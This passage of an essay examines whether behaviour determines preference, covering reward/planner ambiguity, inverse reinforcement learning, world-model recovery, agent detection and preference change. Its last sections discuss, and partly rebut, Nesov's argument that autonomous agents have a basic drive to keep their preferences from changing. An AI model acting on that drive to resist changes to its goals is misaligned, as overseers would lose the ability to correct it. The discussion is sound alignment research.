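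Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would consider reasonable for a human is much more complex. It has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and one person may judge her own values differently depending on the order of the questions. So choosing a pair requires information that the policy doesn't contain. They offer this as a conjecture, and it's the weaker half of their case, since human judgements of rationality might follow a short rule that nobody has found.

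The reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were very simple, reversing it would add only two changes of sign. That small difference could matter, since a standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's probability for each extra bit. If the two signs took ten bits, the reversed pair would be about a thousand times less likely. But using this difference would require knowing which pair was the plain one and which had the extra signs. The route program computes lengths and takes the smaller. Its code resembles a reward for length with a planner that picks the worst option at least as much as it resembles a reward for shortness with a planner that picks the best.

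A machine that acted on the wrong pair could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy, as measured by the same reward. If any reward is possible, then whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the highest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

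### Looking inside

All this concerns outputs, which Nesov had already said weren't enough. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether internal processes help, using the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he has that holding. She can fold or call, which means matching his bet so that they compare cards, and she calls. She may want to win his money or to charm him by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites.

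One possible algorithm estimates from the cards how likely Alice is to win, and calls if the probability is above a half. Another estimates the probability from Bob's confident manner, and calls if it is below a half. Alice seems to want money if she uses the first algorithm, and Bob if she uses the second. Her algorithm therefore distinguishes between these preferences, although her call did not.

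As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose a programmer changed "probability of winning" to "probability of losing" throughout the second algorithm. It would then appear to belong to an Alice who wants money and reads Bob's confidence as a bluff. But Nesov's view disregards changes to variable names. An observer would have to ignore the label and find out whether the number rises when Alice is actually more likely to win. That depends on the cards and on Bob as well as on Alice.

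The route program's steps are evidence against some of the pairs. Its code never looks up a ready-made list of choices, as a planner that ignored rewards might, and it never runs itself to find out what it would do and then gives that action a score of 1. But the steps fit three readings equally well: the first two in the table and the one on which the program likes long routes.

We could narrow the choice by assuming something about how well systems plan, such as that a system gets what it wants more often than not. Over the 100 million offers with segments of 1 to 100 km, the two-digit program takes the shorter route about 57.5 per cent of the time and the longer one about 41.5 per cent. In the rest, the last two digits are equal. The assumption therefore slightly favours the reading that the program prefers short routes over the reading that it prefers long ones. But it favours even more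 the reading that the program prefers smaller last two digits, because the program takes the route with the smaller last two digits every time they differ. The common assumption that people choose well apart from random slips has the same weakness, because it treats an error that someone makes every time as something she wants.

To conclude that the preference is for short routes, an observer has to assume that hardly anyone cares about the last two digits of a distance. This is surely true of drivers, but no fact about the program's steps implies it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share some of these assumptions without having learned them from observation.

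The theorem shows that no observer can derive the right pair from a policy alone, and the poker case suggests that internal steps need interpretation too. Nesov could still be right that behaviour determines preference. If the right normative assumptions are the same for every system, they can be part of f, and two systems that behave alike will still have the same preference. But f would then contain much of what we wanted to learn by studying the system, and two people with different assumptions would be using different functions.

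### Recent results on rewards and world models

Most research on inferring rewards, known as inverse reinforcement learning, assumes a particular planner. A popular choice takes each action with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the action's value, so better actions are more likely and every action happens sometimes. If the woman who had tea on 97 mornings out of 100 and coffee on three chose this way, and each morning was a separate choice, the difference between her rewards for the two drinks would be ln(97/3), or about 3.5. The three coffees would then count as slips, and their rarity would measure how much she prefers tea.

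When one choice affects the next, even a known planner leaves many rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out all the rewards that produce a given policy π:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)].

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, γ discounts later rewards, and ν is any function of states that is 0 at the end. Each choice of ν gives exactly one reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states a similar result, which economists have known since 2002, and stresses that the ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is".

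A reward that fits behaviour perfectly in one environment can mislead in another. Suppose drivers pay £5 on entering a city and get it back on leaving. The payments cancel for anyone who starts and finishes outside the city, so a driver who hates tolls and one who doesn't mind them take the same routes. If roadworks later divert the toll road away from the city, drivers who use it still pay but get no refund, and the two drivers choose different routes.

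Further assumptions can remove the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites van der Laan and colleagues' assumption that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. If we knew that always having coffee was worth nothing to the woman, tea would be worth 3.5. Without such knowledge, researchers may give up exact recovery. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), on games in which one player responds to another's policy, instead looks for a reward that produces approximately the same responses. All these results assume a planner, so we can't use them to determine which row of the route program's table is correct.

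A preference in Nesov's sense also includes a prior, and other recent work tries to recover an agent's picture of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts goals as instructions. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.
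- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another. If n is more than 1, the theorem says that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

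If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.105 for n = 51 and within about 0.011 for n = 5,001. The method gives the agent either-or goals. For example, if a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its choice shows which it is more likely to manage, and enough such choices can be used to estimate the probabilities closely. A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they can reach in one step. Their policies give no information about the probabilities, because the same policy can be optimal whatever the probabilities are.

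The experiments used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) warns that competence is essential, because where an agent doesn't meet the performance bound, someone can construct a false model of the world that explains the same policy.

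In its main form, the theorem recovers how the environment works rather than what the agent believes about it. Richens and colleagues can recover the agent's own model if they instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. Either way, the observer has to know the goal. As they explain, planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal.

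The umbrella example shows how the same behaviour can fit two different preferences. Suppose an agent takes its umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is above 30 per cent. With the earlier utilities of 10, 8 and 0, it is indifferent when it thinks the probability of rain is 20 per cent, so it must believe that forecasters exaggerate. But if it gives carrying an umbrella a utility of 7 instead of 8, it is indifferent at 30 per cent, so it must trust the forecast. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains a related theorem using an agent that switches between two medical treatments, and the calculation works because the observer knows the agent's utilities. The algorithm in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) also takes the utility function as an input.

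Leonard Savage had shown much earlier that an agent's beliefs and utilities can be worked out together from its ranking of all its possible actions, but a policy gives only the top-ranked action. Savage also assumed that the ranking obeys strict axioms of rationality, while Nesov's problem begins with agents that don't obey them.

### Rocks, thermostats and mice

If every policy is compatible with some reward, so is the policy of doing nothing. We could then say that a rock that happens to block a pipe wants to stop the water. This objection differs from the claim that a rock runs every program, because it allows that the rock computes nothing.

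The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance offers a way to be more selective. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, summarise it as the idea that an agent's behaviour "can be usefully understood as trying to optimise an objective". Crediting the rock with a wish to block the pipe isn't useful, because anyone who knows its weight and size can predict that it will stay put. Supposing that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees does help someone who has never seen the wiring predict what it will do. Supposing that a mouse wants cheese may be the only practical way to predict the mouse's behaviour. But usefulness depends on who is making the prediction. An engineer with a circuit diagram gains little by supposing that the thermostat wants anything, and it would be strange if her knowledge took away its preference.

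Kenton and colleagues propose a test that depends less on the observer. They count a system as an agent if it would behave differently were its actions to have different effects. Their example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and goes left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

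0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. Now make the cheese nine times likelier to be on the left, and let the mouse discover this over many trials. It will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four.

The test can also distinguish ends from means. Kenton and his co-authors note in their summary of the paper, also called *Discovering Agents*, that if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice. It cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

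The rock fails the test, since it wouldn't grow if the pipe got wider. The thermostat fails too. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. This contradicts a commenter on Wei Dai's model, who gave the thermostat as a clear case of a system with a preferred state. In ordinary speech, people would probably agree with the commenter, as long as nobody rewires the heater. The blue-minimising robot fails for the same reason as the thermostat, since neither the hologram nor the lens changes what it does. Wei Dai's planning robot behaves in the same way, so it must fail too, although it has a utility function written into it. The test therefore depends only on a system's responses and not on how it produces them, which is less than Nesov wanted to include.

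Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat passes if we count its designers as part of the system, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. Counting the programmer as part of the system would likewise settle the case of the route program. On its own the program fails, since it would carry on unchanged if someone crossed the wires so that the light for route A sent drivers down route B. But suppose its programmer wanted short routes and would have fixed the sum if she had tested a longer trip. Then the program and programmer together aim at short routes, and the choice of 110 km is an error.

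Most drivers would give this answer, but it takes the program's standard from outside the program, which Nesov said one can't do. It also works badly for people. Evolution made us, and would have made us differently if other behaviour had left more descendants, yet a couple who use contraception aren't making a mistake about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise reject the assumption that human goals are roughly evolution's.

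Another commenter on the blue-minimising robot had suggested something close to this test in 2011. Suppose some fact about the world depends on what a system does, and this dependence helps explain why the system does it. The better the explanation, the stronger the case for counting the fact as one of the system's goals. The proposal excludes the empty utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does, because an action can't be explained by the trivial fact that it depends on itself. It also allows for degrees, unlike a simple division into agents and non-agents.

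However, neither proposal can distinguish a preference from its reversal. A mouse that hated cheese, but always did the opposite of what would keep it away from the cheese, would also go right when the cheese was probably on the right. If the cheese moved or the ice changed, it would adapt exactly as the ordinary mouse does.

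## Telling an error from a change of preference

When someone moves the cheese, the mouse on the icy squares starts going left, and we don't conclude that it has stopped liking cheese. Other changes in behaviour are harder to interpret. A driver who always took the shortest road and now takes a longer one may have heard about roadworks, misread the map, or come to care about the scenery. On Nesov's account, behaviour determines preference, so any change in behaviour might seem to imply a change in preference.

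A change in behavior does not by itself show a change in strategy. A woman who takes her umbrella on dark mornings and leaves it at home on bright ones has a single strategy that covers both. To show that her strategy had changed, an observer would need to see two different outputs for the same history.

### Learning

In *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, whpearson describes a religious believer who refuses cryonics, then signs up after he stops believing in souls. One strategy can cover both choices, but this isn't enough to show that he has kept the same preference. His strategy also covers what he would do after seeing a hypnotist, or after a salesman had frightened him for an hour, and he might sign up then too.

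What matters is how he ranked these responses beforehand. Let h be everything that happens to him between January and June, and let x and y be two ways in which he could act from June on. A reasonable test is that his preference stays the same through h if, for every such x and y,

he ranks "x if h happens" above "y if h happens" in January exactly when he ranks x above y in June.

The woman with the umbrella passes a test of this kind, because before she looked out of the window she already preferred to carry it if the sky was dark. The believer passes if, in January, he would already have preferred to sign up if he found good evidence against souls. Many believers might agree to that, if they refuse cryonics only because they think they don't need it. But some regard doubt as a temptation and would rather keep refusing whatever they read. If one of them signs up in June, he fails the test.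 Nesov could reply that on unlimited reflection this man wouldn't want to act on a false belief. That may be true of him, but we can't establish it just by noting that his strategy covered the case.

Not everyone treats such cases as learning. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes extrinsic preferences, which depend on beliefs, from intrinsic ones, which don't. Someone who eats fish instead of meat only to lower her cholesterol has an extrinsic preference for fish, and she will lose it if she learns that fish doesn't help. Classical decision theory allows for such changes but keeps intrinsic preferences fixed. The paper argues that intrinsic preferences change too. In its example, a woman who has never heard of turmeric prefers fish to soup. One day she has a delicious soup, asks what is in it, and from then on prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. The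 paper counts this as a change in her intrinsic preferences, because she couldn't have had a preference about turmeric before she knew of it, and the discovery reversed part of her old ranking.

By the test above, her liking for the soup may not be a change of preference. Before she tasted it, she could have said that if she found a soup she liked better than fish, she would want to have it again. On Nesov's account, her ordering of strategies covers soups she has never heard of, and by tasting this one she only learns which part of the ordering applies.

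Another of their examples is harder. A woman enjoys smoking, but she also wants a healthy life in which her friends don't nag her. She decides that such a life matters more and quits, though she still craves cigarettes. After months without one, the craving turns into an aversion. According to Cadilhac and colleagues, this last change involves no discovery, deliberation or new belief. Whether it passes the test depends on what she wanted while she still smoked. If she smoked only for enjoyment, she would presumably have agreed that she should stop if she came to hate it. If she thought of smoking as part of who she was, and dreaded becoming someone who disliked it, then her preference has changed.

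### A typed word and a flipped bit

Suppose the full adder also stores a score for the scenery along each road. It compares scenery scores if the driver has typed "holiday" and lengths otherwise. One driver types "holiday", and the program sends her along the coast. Her neighbour types nothing, but a stray particle hits the chip in his car and flips one bit of the stored program, which now treats every trip as a holiday. He gets the coast road too, today and on all later trips.

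The woman's program has the same strategy as before, but in the neighbour's car the same inputs now lead to different outputs. The old strategy s and the new strategy s′ give s(h) ≠ s′(h) for every history h in which nobody has typed "holiday" and the more scenic route is the longer one. The particle replaced the program with a different one, rather than being an input that the old strategy covered.

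The altered program may prefer scenic routes, or it may still prefer short ones and have a lasting fault in how it looks for them. Its behavior alone doesn't show which, because on Nesov's view, systems that behave differently can share a preference.

The rest of the program could be evidence of either an error or a new preference. Suppose it also has the routine that rechecks the sums after ten seconds. If the flipped bit affects only the original comparison, the routine will still compare lengths and switch the driver back to the short route whenever he waits, which makes it more natural to call the change a fault. If the bit affects the routine as well, nothing in the program favours short routes any longer, and the case for a new preference is stronger. Some memory chips use extra bits to detect and undo a single flip. Such a repair would be weaker evidence of an error than it looks,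 because the chip would undo a flip in any program, whatever its effect on the routes.

Another possible test is whether the altered system would undo the change if it could examine and rewrite itself. This test draws on Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an article from a website on AI alignment, according to which a sufficiently advanced AI would fix mistakes in its computer vision but not in its decision theory, the method by which it gets from preferences to actions. Preferences are like decision theory in this respect. An agent that wants short routes and misreads signposts has a reason to repair its vision, which is to find shorter routes. An agent that has come to want scenic routes has no such reason to restore its old interest in length. By this test, a flip caused a fault if the altered system would want to undo it, and changed the system's preference if the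 system would want to keep the result.

By this test, a change to an agent's prior also counts as a change of preference. Arbital notes that an agent with a prior will by default want copies of itself to have the same prior, or that prior updated on evidence. This agrees with Nesov's notion, which includes the prior in the preference. Suppose a particle raised the umbrella agent's prior probability of rain from 10 to 50 per cent. The agent would start carrying an umbrella without any new evidence. The altered agent would find nothing to correct, though an outsider might call its new prior a mistaken belief.

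The test is less useful for the route program, which can't examine itself. To say what it would do if it could, we would have to imagine adding a part that judged changes by some standard. That part would undo the flip if it judged changes by length but not if it judged them by scenery, so our choice of standard would settle the question.

### When an observer should infer a change

With people, an observer seldom knows of anything as definite as the particle. She has ascribed certain preferences to someone, and then the person does something that contradicts them. Grüne describes five ways of explaining this, roughly in the order in which she should try them:

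- The person made a mistake. She misjudged her own preferences, ignored the available evidence, or didn't think hard enough. If she agrees afterwards that she acted against her preferences, this confirms the explanation.
- Something outside her preferences interfered, such as drugs, exhaustion or illness. If the interference was temporary, her earlier pattern should return when it ends.
- The observer misdescribed the options, as someone would who thought that Sen's guest was only choosing between an apple and nothing.
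- The theory of preference that the observer is using is wrong. Grüne reserves this for systematic deviations, and for cases in which an alternative theory is available.
- The person's preferences have changed.

Grüne accepts that a preference has changed only if the other explanations fail and the observer can identify something that might have caused the change. He presumes that preferences stay the same unless there is a discernible cause to change them. The cause is only secondary evidence, though, because nobody has found causes that change preferences reliably. For example, only some of the people who see many advertisements for a low-carbohydrate diet take it up.

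An observer could still use this to avoid ever admitting that an ascription was wrong, by calling every action that doesn't fit it a change of preference. Grüne answers that a change in one preference usually requires changes in others, and that these have consequences the observer can check. In his example, Hubert moves to a town with three restaurants. He prefers Thai food to Italian and Italian to Chinese, and so, by transitivity, Thai to Chinese. Later he comes to prefer Chinese to Thai. If he kept both of his original preferences, his preferences would now be circular.

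Grüne's method keeps the new preference, restores consistency, and gives up no more of the old preferences than it has to. Two rankings meet these conditions. The ranking Italian, Chinese, Thai keeps Hubert's preference for Italian over Chinese, while Chinese, Thai, Italian keeps his preference for Thai over Italian. Grüne chooses between them by asking which of these old preferences is more entrenched, meaning Hubert has better reasons for it. Hubert has preferred Thai to Italian for longer and has compared the two more often, so the ranking becomes Chinese, Thai, Italian. Without this information, the observer would have to give up both old preferences.

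The new ranking predicts that Hubert will choose Chinese over Italian, which nobody has yet seen him do. If he ordered Chinese by mistake, he should go back to Thai food and still choose Italian over Chinese. So further meals can help the observer decide whether he made a mistake or his preference changed.

They help less with the flipped bit. The particle is an outside influence, like a drug, but its effect is permanent. Grüne thinks that a permanent disturbance usually makes a theory of preference inapplicable, unless its effect is local enough for a new pattern to form. The program's behaviour forms a new pattern, so we could describe the particle either as a disturbance or as the cause of a new preference. The choice makes little difference for Grüne's purposes, because he wants to explain and predict behaviour, and the neighbour will keep getting the coast road on either description.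 But it matters to an engineer who has to decide which preference to build into the program's successor.

### Keeping a preference from drifting

Nesov thought that an agent generally has a reason to stop its own preference from changing. In the thread, he quoted two definitions from one of his blog posts. An agent is autonomous if it has a prospect of open-ended development and a chance to significantly influence the whole world. He thought that humanity is autonomous in this sense, and that small groups of clever people probably would be too if they lived much longer. A mouse has a preference but isn't autonomous. An agent is reflectively consistent if it can preserve its preference into the future without creating independent agents that have different preferences.

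His argument for wanting reflective consistency seems to be this:

1. An agent's preference ranks what happens in the future as well as what happens now.
2. What happens in the future depends partly on what the agent, or whatever replaces it, does then.
3. A successor with a different preference will act on that one, and the results will usually be worse by the agent's present preference.

So the agent has a reason to prevent the change. Nesov added that drift doesn't correct itself, because once a preference has shifted, the agent judges by the new one and has no reason to shift it back. Many small changes could therefore add up to a large one, even if none looked threatening. Nesov called keeping one's preference fixed a basic drive, which autonomous agents tend to have unless someone specifically designs them otherwise.

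rwallace offered himself in the thread as a counterexample, saying that he didn't want to become reflectively consistent in Nesov's sense. Nesov replied that whatever rwallace wanted was an implicit, consistent statement about all time, so the most general way to grant his wish would be to set up an agent that carried out this statement for ever. rwallace said he would prefer people not to die, but wouldn't forcibly stop anyone who chose to, so he would not wish for a genie that always prevented death. Nesov pointed out that the genie's instructions could include conditions. rwallace answered that he also cared about how an outcome came about, that he had no single ranking of all outcomes, and that he might be mistaken in some of his preferences.

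Nesov was right that a fixed preference can include conditions, such as an exception for people who choose to die or a ban on unethical means. It can even include a wish that one's later changes of mind count. But someone with that wish has no reason to resist those changes, so her opinions can change a good deal while her preference, in Nesov's sense, stays the same.

A stronger objection is that rwallace has no single ranking. Grüne also thinks complete rankings are unrealistic, and gives the example that someone may reasonably have no preference between the destruction of Mars and that of Venus. If that person later forms one, it won't conflict with anything they preferred before, and they had no reason to prevent it. Nesov's argument would apply only to changes that reversed a preference they already had.

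The argument doesn't follow from the claim that behaviour determines preference. That claim concerns what makes a system have a given preference, and it allows the preference to be about anything. The route program compares the two routes on offer, and nothing it does concerns the routes it will pick next year, so by its own standard it has no reason to avoid the particle. Defining preference as an ordering of whole strategies doesn't change this, because the ordering could depend only on each strategy's first output. Nesov also needs to assume that the agent cares about the future and doesn't simply defer to what its successors will want. A mother who wants her children to choose their own careers cares about the future, but she has no reason to make them share her tastes.

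People also think they should protect a present preference in some cases but not in others. Cadilhac and colleagues discuss two examples from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In one, a man is excited about an expensive holiday. He can book it at once or wait until morning, when there is a 50 per cent chance that he will no longer think it worth the price. In the other, he is at a market and believes that the goods are never worth what the hawkers ask. He can ignore the hawkers or listen to them, with a 50 per cent chance that they will talk him into buying. Waiting and listening carry the same chance of reversing his present preference, yet it seems sensible to wait before booking the holiday and to ignore the hawkers. Cadilhac and colleagues explain this by a further preference for not being impulsive, which concerns what kind of agent he is and not only what he ends up with.

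Nesov did not recommend ignoring arguments either. Wei Dai had said he didn't know what many of his preferences should be, and asked how he could find out except by listening to arguments. Nesov described a trade-off. People don't respond to arguments fully rationally, so listening may alter their preference, which is bad by the standard of the original preference. But listening also gives them a clearer understanding of a preference close to the original, which helps them act on it better. Refusing to listen is also a choice, and may be the worse one. Nesov compared useful arguments to proofs, which help someone work out an answer without changing it. In practice, a person who has just changed his mind may find it hard to tell whether he has worked out his preference or altered it, because he finds the argument convincing either way.

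### Copying an agent

Copying a whole agent might preserve its preference. On Nesov's view, an exact copy has the same preference as the original, but it would also make the same errors. A copy of the woman at the safe, in the same hurry, would dial 1,000,001. Copying her wouldn't prevent drift either, since a hawker who could persuade her could also persuade her copy.

Wei Dai raised a similar worry about Nesov's plan for Friendly AI. Nesov had proposed to define a preference by the process that would discover it, and Wei Dai asked how building a machine on this basis would make people better off. It seemed to him that the machine would just contain exact simulations of people, who would build another machine to work out their own preferences, and so on without end.

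Nesov answered that the machine would look for strategies that were better by the same preference, and that even if it found none, it would at least have to keep the preference from drifting. In the umbrella example, suppose a woman's ordering is 01 > 11 > 00 > 10, but out of habit she never carries an umbrella, so her strategy is 00. A copy of her would get soaked whenever she would, but a machine that had her ordering, and only enough time to compare 00 with 11, would choose 11 and always carry one. With more time it would find 01 and carry one only in the rainy world. It could do this without simulating her.

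But the machine can improve on her strategy only because it already has her ordering. Nesov said that since he had never described a way of extracting a preference from a person, he didn't see where Wei Dai found a regress. There would be a regress if the only definition of Wei Dai's preference were "whatever his process of discovery would arrive at", and that process consisted of building a machine with his preference and asking it. The definition would then refer to itself, and any ordering would satisfy it, as any number satisfies x = x. To avoid this, the process has to reach an answer at some point without such a machine. Wei Dai might do so by thinking it over himself, but then his mistakes could affect which preference the machine received.
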